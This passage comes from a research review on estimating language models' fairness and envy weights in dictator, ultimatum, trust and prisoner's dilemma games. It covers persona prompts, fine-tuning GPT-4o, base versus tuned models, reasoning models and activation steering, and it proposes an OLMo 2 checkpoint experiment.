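Refusals do not seem to explain the GPT-3.5 results. The design and published counts imply that about 2% of dictator-game answers under selfish personas were refusals or invalid responses, compared with 9% under neutral prompts. Studies of personas should report these rates separately for each persona, because an overall rate can hide differences between them.

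### Competitive personas

A competitive player wants to be further ahead and dislikes being behind, so it has a negative guilt weight β and a positive envy weight α. The inequality-seeking personas in Abels and colleagues' study value any gap between the payoffs, including one that leaves the model behind, so they are not competitive in this sense.

One of these personas gives equal weight to the model's own payoff and to the size of the gap between the two players' payoffs, which means β = −1 and α = −1 in the usual notation. When behind, such a player cares only about the partner's payoff, so it would choose 30 points for itself and 90 for its partner over 40 and 60. A competitive player would choose 40 and 60.

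Models closely followed the simplest instruction, to care only about widening the gap. The target equality weight was −1, and the estimates averaged −0.99 in the games and −0.97 in the questionnaire choices. When the persona combined the gap with another goal and the target was −0.5, the estimates averaged only −0.27 and −0.34. This shortfall concerns a taste for inequality, so it does not show whether models resist competing.

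The GPT-3.5 personas were more competitive in character. One described an athlete "driven by the desire to win at any cost". But neither game let GPT-3.5 give up some of its own points to reduce its partner's, so the results don't show whether it was playing competitively or selfishly.

A suitable persona would specify how much the partner's loss is worth, such as "Each point the other player loses is worth a quarter of a point to you." The utility is then x − 0.25y, where x is the model's payoff and y is the partner's. Dividing by 0.75 makes the coefficients add up to 1 and gives β = −0.33 and α = 0.33. An instruction to maximise only the margin, x − y, would not work as a numerical target because its coefficients add up to zero.

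Two menus can test the persona:

| Situation | Option A | Option B | Selfish | Competitive | Seeks inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 90, 60 | 80, 10 | A | B | B |
| Behind | 40, 100 | 30, 50 | A | B | A |

Only the competitive player gives up points to reduce the partner's payoff in both situations. To estimate how competitive the model is, the researcher can vary how many points the partner loses for each point the model gives up, and fit both weights without restricting their signs.

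### What a fitted weight can explain

If the model passes these checks, fitting the same utility function with and without the persona can show which concerns remain and how strong they are. In the questionnaire results above, the three 2026 models almost completely dropped their concern for the partner when instructed to through a persona, but kept some concern for the environment. A single rate of generous choices could not have separated these two concerns.

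A fit can also show how precisely a model follows instructions. In the games, personas with target material weights of one third and one half produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The models followed extreme priorities much more accurately than these intermediate ones. A study of shortfall should therefore include several levels of selfishness, and a generous persona to show how far prompts can move the weight in the other direction.

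The researcher should estimate the noise scale separately for each persona and test the fitted weights on menus and persona wordings not used in the fit. If the weight estimated under a selfish persona correctly predicts the point in new menus at which the model stops giving, the shortfall is more than a summary of the original choices.

However, the estimate does not show where the shortfall came from. A strong concern for fairness might come from the original training text, general instruction tuning or safety tuning. A researcher can attribute it to safety tuning only by comparing the same model at different training stages, using the same personas and menus.

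Experiments on a network's internal activity cannot replace that comparison. In the currency-trading version of the game, Cook and colleagues recorded how activity differed between prompts describing "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They then used the difference to adjust the networks in the ordinary dictator game. The adjustment moved offers from Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 2 towards zero. These models can therefore make selfish offers, but the result does not show which stage of training made them usually share.

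A high starting weight is not enough to make a model resist a persona. Without a persona, the 2026 models' questionnaire choices put a weight of about 0.5 on the partner's payoff, not far below GPT-4o's guilt weight of 0.61. Under selfish personas, the 2026 models' altruism share fell almost to zero, while GPT-4o's replies to cooperation did not change. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks and prompts differed. But if the starting weight were the main cause of resistance, we would expect the altruism share to have fallen much less. Resistance may depend more on how readily instructions change these preference weights than on how high they were to begin with.

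## Measuring how fine-tuning moves the weights

A researcher can test whether training changed a model's fairness weights by fitting the same utility function before and after each stage. The researcher must give both versions of the model the same menus in the same wordings, because a change in wording alone can shift the estimates.

The researcher adds the two versions' log-likelihoods and maximises the total four times: with β and λ shared, with only λ free to differ, with only β free to differ, and with both free. The researcher can treat the envy weight α the same way as β. If letting β differ clearly improves a fit in which λ already differs, training changed the guilt weight β. The usual test doubles the gain in log-likelihood and compares it with a chi-squared distribution, which shows how large a gain chance alone would produce. That test treats every run as independent, so resampling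 whole wordings is safer.

λ should be allowed to differ before and after fine-tuning, because a change in λ can look like a change in the guilt weight β. For example, if a model chooses 50 points each over 90 for itself and 10 for its partner in 73% of runs before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards, β may have risen from 0.55 to 0.60 with λ fixed at 4. Or β may have stayed at 0.60 while λ fell from 8 to 4, which would mean the model only became more consistent. A menu in which the model can give up 12 of its 90 points to raise its partner's payoff from 10 to 14 separates these explanations. The share of runs in which the model gives would rise from 31% to 35% if β rose, but fall from 43% to 35% if λ fell.

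Training can also change choices in a way that neither parameter describes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite a theoretical result about where such training ends up if it fully succeeds. The probability of each answer is then proportional to its old probability times exp(r/c), where r is the reward and c is the strength of the penalty. For a menu with two options, this means

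new log-odds = old log-odds + (r_fair − r_selfish)/c

If raters reward the fair answer by the same amount whatever the payoffs, training adds a constant to the log-odds of choosing it. A model with β = 0.2 and λ = 4 that gains a constant of 8 will choose 50 each over 90 for itself and 10 for its partner in 88% of runs. A model with β = 0.6, the same λ and no constant will do so equally often. But the first model will also give up 12 points to give its partner 4 in over 99% of runs, compared with 35% for the second. The joint fit should therefore include a constant for the fairer option. If only that constant changes, training has taught the model to prefer fair answers without changing how it trades its own points against the gap.

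The researcher should then use the fitted weights to predict choices in games that played no part in the training.

### Base models as subjects

The earliest stage, the base model, is the hardest to measure. It continues text, so it may respond to a dictator-game prompt by adding another rule or starting a new question instead of choosing a split.

Shapira and colleagues dealt with this by ending each prompt with the opening of a data record that had a field for the decision. Base models then put about 90% of their probability on the words for the available choices, compared with less than 10% without this structure. In each family of games, they dropped any pair of models if either model put less than 80% on those words. A study of fairness weights should do the same and report the share at every stage, because odds calculated from only a few percent of the probability are unreliable.

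Assistants are also trained on a chat format that base models are not trained on, so a comparison that gives each model its own format mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format. Shapira and colleagues ran their comparison with each model in its own format, with both in plain text, and with both in the chat format, and found the same main result each time.

A base model predicts how a document continues, so even when its answers are clean, its fitted β describes the kind of participant it predicts in such a document. If it predicts that some participants share half and others share nothing, a fit with a single β and λ will treat the difference between them as noise. A fall in λ after instruction tuning may then mean that tuning narrowed the model's answers to one type of participant. Fitting a finite mixture at each stage would show this.

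Persona prompts also need rewording for base models. "You care only about your own payoff" is an instruction to an assistant, and a base model, which continues documents, may not follow it. A description of the participant, such as "The participant cares only about their own earnings", suits a base model better.

### Training GPT-4o on computed choices

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices they calculated from a utility function with known weights, so their experiment is a kind of parameter recovery with a real language model.

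They created two agents, a selfish one trained on data from a player with no social weights and a moral one trained on data from a player with κ = 0.5 and no envy or guilt. Each agent trained on 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and each example contained the arithmetic followed by the best strategy. The calculations assumed that others behave like the human subjects in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, where 33% cooperated when moving first, 28% cooperated after cooperation and 11% cooperated after defection.

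In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. A selfish first mover expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting. The correct answer is therefore to cooperate when moving first and to defect in reply to either move.

Lu and colleagues then ran both agents through the same 18 games as before and refitted the utility function.

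| | GPT-4o before | Selfish agent: target | Selfish agent: fitted | Moral agent: target | Moral agent: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy α | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt β | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kantian κ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Noise λ | 1.8 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 2.4 |

Fine-tuning lowered the guilt weight in both agents and raised κ, the weight on Kantian concern, most in the agent trained to have that concern. But the selfish agent appears to retain a third of its original guilt weight and to have gained a Kantian concern that was absent from its training data.

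#### The selfish agent

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the agent defected in reply to cooperation in every run, even when cooperating would have cost it 5 points and raised its partner's payoff from 20 to 75. Taken one at a time, these replies put β below about 0.08 and κ below about 0.05. Training therefore removed nearly all the guilt from its replies in the game it had practised.

The pooled weights fail to predict those replies. Given the agent's first move and stated beliefs, the weights imply that it should usually return cooperation in the game where the payoff is 65 for mutual cooperation and 80 for exploitation, but it never did.

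The selection of training examples probably explains much of the mismatch. Lu and colleagues picked 80% of the payoffs so that the selfish player's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as altruists. A selfish player and one who also dislikes being behind make the same choices unless the selfish player cooperates first. If Lu and colleagues compared these two types when picking payoffs, as their explanation implies, at least 320 of the 400 answers gave the same strategy of cooperating first and then defecting whatever happens.

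An agent can learn that answer without doing the arithmetic. The selfish agent cooperated first in every run of all six prisoner's dilemmas, although defecting had a higher expected payoff in each, given its stated beliefs. Even with the beliefs used in training, cooperating first has the higher expected payoff in only one of the six. The fitted κ then has to account for these first moves. A Kantian player has a reason to cooperate first, because two players who follow the agent's strategy average 50 points, while two who always defect get between 15 and 30.

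Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is instead poorly identified, which happens when a player's beliefs match its own strategy. This explanation does not fit the selfish agent well, because it estimated the chance of each cooperative move at about 50% while its own strategy never varied.

The other games raised the estimates of guilt and noise. In the trust game, the selfish agent returned money in 55% of runs, but in a pattern that no guilt weight can produce. It returned money in 82% of runs when it lost 40 points by doing so and its partner gained 40, and in 36% when it lost 10 points and its partner gained 50.

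In the ultimatum game, the agent trained on selfish choices rejected a split of 25 points for itself and 75 for the other player in 76% of runs, even though rejection left it with 10. This would require an envy weight above 0.3. GPT-4o had accepted that offer every time before the training, so the training made the agent give up points. The agent may have carried over a habit of answering 1 as first mover and 0 as second mover, which in the ultimatum game appears to mean offering an equal split and rejecting an unequal one. But it accepted offers of 30 points or more almost every time, so this habit cannot be the full explanation. Swapping the meanings of the digits would test whether the habit plays a part.

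The estimate of 0.22 therefore averages almost no guilt in one game with erratic replies in another. It also depends on the cues about the agent's identity. When Lu and colleagues left these out, the selfish agent returned money in 9% of runs instead of 55%. They describe the cues' effect as limited, but a fit to the choices made without them would probably give a much lower guilt weight.

#### The moral agent

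Poor identification is a better explanation for the moral agent, whose stated beliefs closely matched its strategy in most of the prisoner's dilemmas. Its replies to cooperation can therefore be used to estimate little more than the combined weight (β + κ)/(1 + κ), which is 0.33 for the target weights, 0.60 for the fitted ones and 0.63 for GPT-4o before training. The moral agent was still too ready to return cooperation, and any other split between β and κ with the same combined weight would also miss the target.

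The beliefs used in the fit may be partly responsible. In one game, mutual cooperation pays 55 and exploitation pays 90. The agent always returned cooperation, although a player with κ = 0.5 and the agent's stated beliefs would score about 5 points more by defecting. With the beliefs used in training, the difference is only 0.4 points. If the agent learned from the training beliefs but reported others, only guilt could explain its cooperation in the fit.

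One result suggests that the agent learned something specifically Kantian. In the game where mutual cooperation gives each player only 45, the players average 50 if one exploits the other, because they get 90 and 10. Under the utility function used in training, the best plan, by a tiny margin, is to defect first and to cooperate after a defection. Without identity cues, the moral agent followed this plan in every run. Guilt can't explain this, because it doesn't affect replies to defection.

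The Kantian weight did not carry over to pricing. Lu and colleagues had two copies of each agent compete as sellers for 300 rounds. Self-interested sellers in a single round would charge 1.47, and the price that maximises their joint profit is 1.93. A seller who considers what would happen if the rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more, so two sellers with κ = 0.5 would settle at about 1.71. The moral agents charged the lowest prices of any agents, 1.44 when the prompt emphasised undercutting and 1.64 when it emphasised long-run profit. Lu and colleagues call these low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but the utility function behind the training data predicts higher ones.

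#### Separating the causes

Incomplete learning may also contribute to the errors, since the agents trained on only 400 examples. The test could not show how much they had learned, because it limited answers to 20 characters, while the training answers set out the arithmetic first. A better test would begin with new prisoner's dilemmas in the training format, with room to reason. If the agents solve those correctly, they learned the task, and the errors come from the answer format or the change of game. The researcher can then remove the room to reason and change the game in separate steps. Training on a random sample of payoffs would show how much the filter mattered.

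The experiment shows that a small amount of further training can greatly reduce GPT-4o's fairness in one game. OpenAI had already finished its own safety tuning by then, so the results cannot explain what made GPT-4o fair.

The results of Lu and colleagues also hint that fairness and safety can change separately. On a test of resistance to prompts designed to extract harmful answers, the fine-tuned model scored 0.84 and the original GPT-4o scored 0.22. The fine-tuned model also complied slightly more often with harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Lu and colleagues do not specify which of their two agents they tested. If it was the selfish one, a model can become much less generous in a game while becoming harder to misuse.

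### Comparisons of base and tuned models

In the largest comparison of base and tuned models, Shapira and colleagues measured how well the probabilities from 120 pairs of models matched 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. Each pair had a base model and a tuned version from the same developer. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

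The result reversed in one-shot matrix games, where the tuned model won 57 of 71 comparisons. Tuned models also did better in the opening round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts predictions towards how people are supposed to behave and away from the retaliation and bluffing that develop over repeated play.

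Their explanation is that human raters approve of cooperative and fair answers. But the norm they measured in the one-shot games was the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with it, compared with 0.28 for the base models. Being closer to this norm does not mean being fairer, because the equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect.

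A model's own choices can also differ from those it predicts for others. GPT-4o, for example, cooperated far more often than it expected others to. A tuned model might predict more selfishness in people and still share more of its own points. The study therefore shows that tuning changes how models represent behaviour in games, but not whether it raises β.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked models to choose an action for someone whose personal preference conflicts with a local custom. For example, a dinner guest in India can wait for the host or start eating while the food is hot. Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to allow the personal preference and moved a small Qwen model slightly in the same direction. It made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the custom, with the largest shift in Mistral.

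These choices involve no payoffs, and a wish to eat hot food is little evidence of envy or guilt. Still, the opposite shifts are a reason not to assume that tuning moves every model towards the socially approved answer. If guilt weights vary in the same way, a result from one developer's models may not apply to another's.

### Reasoning can reduce cooperation without more training

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), GPT-4o played a public goods game with three others. Contributions double, and the four players share the total equally. A player who expects everyone else to contribute will also contribute if β is above 0.5. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered directly and in 33% when it worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

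The network's weights were the same in each condition, so the fall can't be a change in something training fixed. However, the steps, which GPT-4o wrote itself, may have pushed it towards selfishness. In one published example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

Li and Shirado also compared four models with counterparts that reason before answering.

| Models compared | Dictator gift | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good |
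|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell far more than giving in the OpenAI and Google pairs. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16% of dictator games, but its overall average of 42% implies that it gave about half on average in the rest. Most of its gifts therefore still suggest a guilt weight above 0.5. It may have stopped cooperating because its beliefs changed and it expected the others to defect. DeepSeek-V3, without explicit reasoning, also shared almost equally as a dictator but hardly ever cooperated. A fit that ignored beliefs would wrongly attribute the low cooperation to low guilt.

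DeepSeek-R1's gifts stayed close to 28% of the pot, which a linear utility function cannot produce. The model may have been reproducing the published human average.

The clearest published fits for models with and without reasoning training are for Microsoft's Phi 4 family. Microsoft made Phi 4 Reasoning for maths and logic problems, and gave Phi 4 Reasoning Plus additional reinforcement learning. Cook and colleagues estimate a guilt weight of 1.48 for Phi 4 and 2.02 for Reasoning Plus. The exact values are unreliable, but the offers used to estimate them show no sign that this training reduced guilt.

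Whether giving fell at all depends on the prompt:

| Average offer | Adviser | Direct address | Role of Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |

Phi 4 appeared more selfish after reasoning training under the adviser prompt but not under the Player A prompt, so a study using only one of them could reach a different conclusion from a study using the other. To separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning during the test, researchers should test every version with and without reasoning where possible.

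### Changing activations instead of parameters

Researchers can also change a model's giving by adjusting its internal activity while it answers. If h is the activity at one layer of the network, they replace it with

h′ = h + s·v

where v is a direction associated with a concept such as fairness, and s sets the strength and sign of the change. The parameters and the prompt stay the same.

Cook and colleagues used control vectors to lower several models' dictator offers, and applying the vectors in reverse moved offers closer to half. Even Gemma 3, which offered nothing by default, moved towards equal offers when they applied the vector at extreme strengths. So a model that never shares may still have internal activity that can produce sharing, and a very low guilt weight does not mean that the model lacks a concept of fairness.

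In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the generous direction that Zhang and colleagues found also raised gifts in dictator games where each unit given was worth either a quarter of a unit or four units to the recipient, and it increased contributions to a public good.

More surprisingly, it raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder in the ultimatum game. A player who became more generous would accept less. A higher minimum corresponds to a higher envy weight α, so the direction seems closer to a preference for equal shares than to altruism. Or it may only increase the numbers the model gives when dividing money. The stable answers to the three reasoning puzzles do not rule this out, because puzzles have correct answers, which may make their numbers harder to shift. A stricter check would be to ask the model how much it would keep, so that a more generous answer is a smaller number.

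These experiments strengthen the causal case because changing the activity changes the choice while everything else stays fixed, but they do not show which weight moved. A researcher could find out by fitting the utility function at several values of s. If β rises steadily with s and predicts choices from new menus, the direction acts like a guilt weight. If only the constant for the fairer option grows, it acts like a rule in favour of fair answers.

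The two studies also leave open where the activity came from. Both groups found their directions with prompts that told models which character to adopt, so the directions may describe how a persona works rather than why the model shares without one. Zhang and colleagues did not test a base version of Llama. If a direction found in the assistant also changes giving in the base model, the representation probably predates instruction tuning, though later training might still have made the model use it more often.

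### An experiment that could isolate safety tuning

The most direct test would use an open model whose developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. AllenAI's OLMo 2 is a good candidate because it comes with checkpoints, training code and data samples. The researcher would fit the weights before and after every training stage, once each with a neutral prompt, a selfish persona and a generous persona.

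The guilt weights below are invented to show how different explanations would appear in the results. "Before" and "after" refer to the safety-tuning stage.

| Explanation | Before, neutral | Before, selfish persona | After, neutral | After, selfish persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning adds guilt that the persona cannot remove | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safety tuning adds guilt, but the persona removes it | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
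| The persistent guilt came from an earlier stage | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safety tuning makes the model ignore selfish personas | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the top row supports the claim that safety tuning leaves the model with a high fairness weight, which then keeps it fair. In the bottom row, the persona shortfall after tuning is the same, but the neutral weight never changed. Safety tuning there affected which instructions the model follows, and the size of the weight would not explain the resistance. A study that tested only the finished assistant could not distinguish these two explanations.

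The "before" checkpoint must already follow instructions, since otherwise it may fail to adopt a persona simply because it can't follow the prompt. The researcher should also include a persona unrelated to fairness, such as an impatient person choosing between payments now and later. If safety tuning weakens that persona too, the model has become less responsive to personas in general.

Published checkpoints may not be enough to isolate the effect of safety examples. Developers can mix these examples with ordinary requests in a single stage, so comparing the weights before and after that stage would measure the combined effect. The researcher would need to run the stage twice from the same checkpoint, once with the safety examples and once with an equal number of ordinary examples in their place. Repeating each run several times with different random seeds would show how much the weights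 vary between training runs.

The menus should include thresholds above 0.6, and the fit should exclude at least one whole game. If safety tuning raises β and the new value predicts choices in the excluded game under the selfish persona, that result will support the explanation, because the prediction could have been wrong.

Before any retraining, the researcher should check that the fully fine-tuned model still shares the pot when it is given a selfish persona and the other player has no move. OLMo 2 offered about half of the pot by default, but we cannot infer from that how it responds to an instruction to be selfish.
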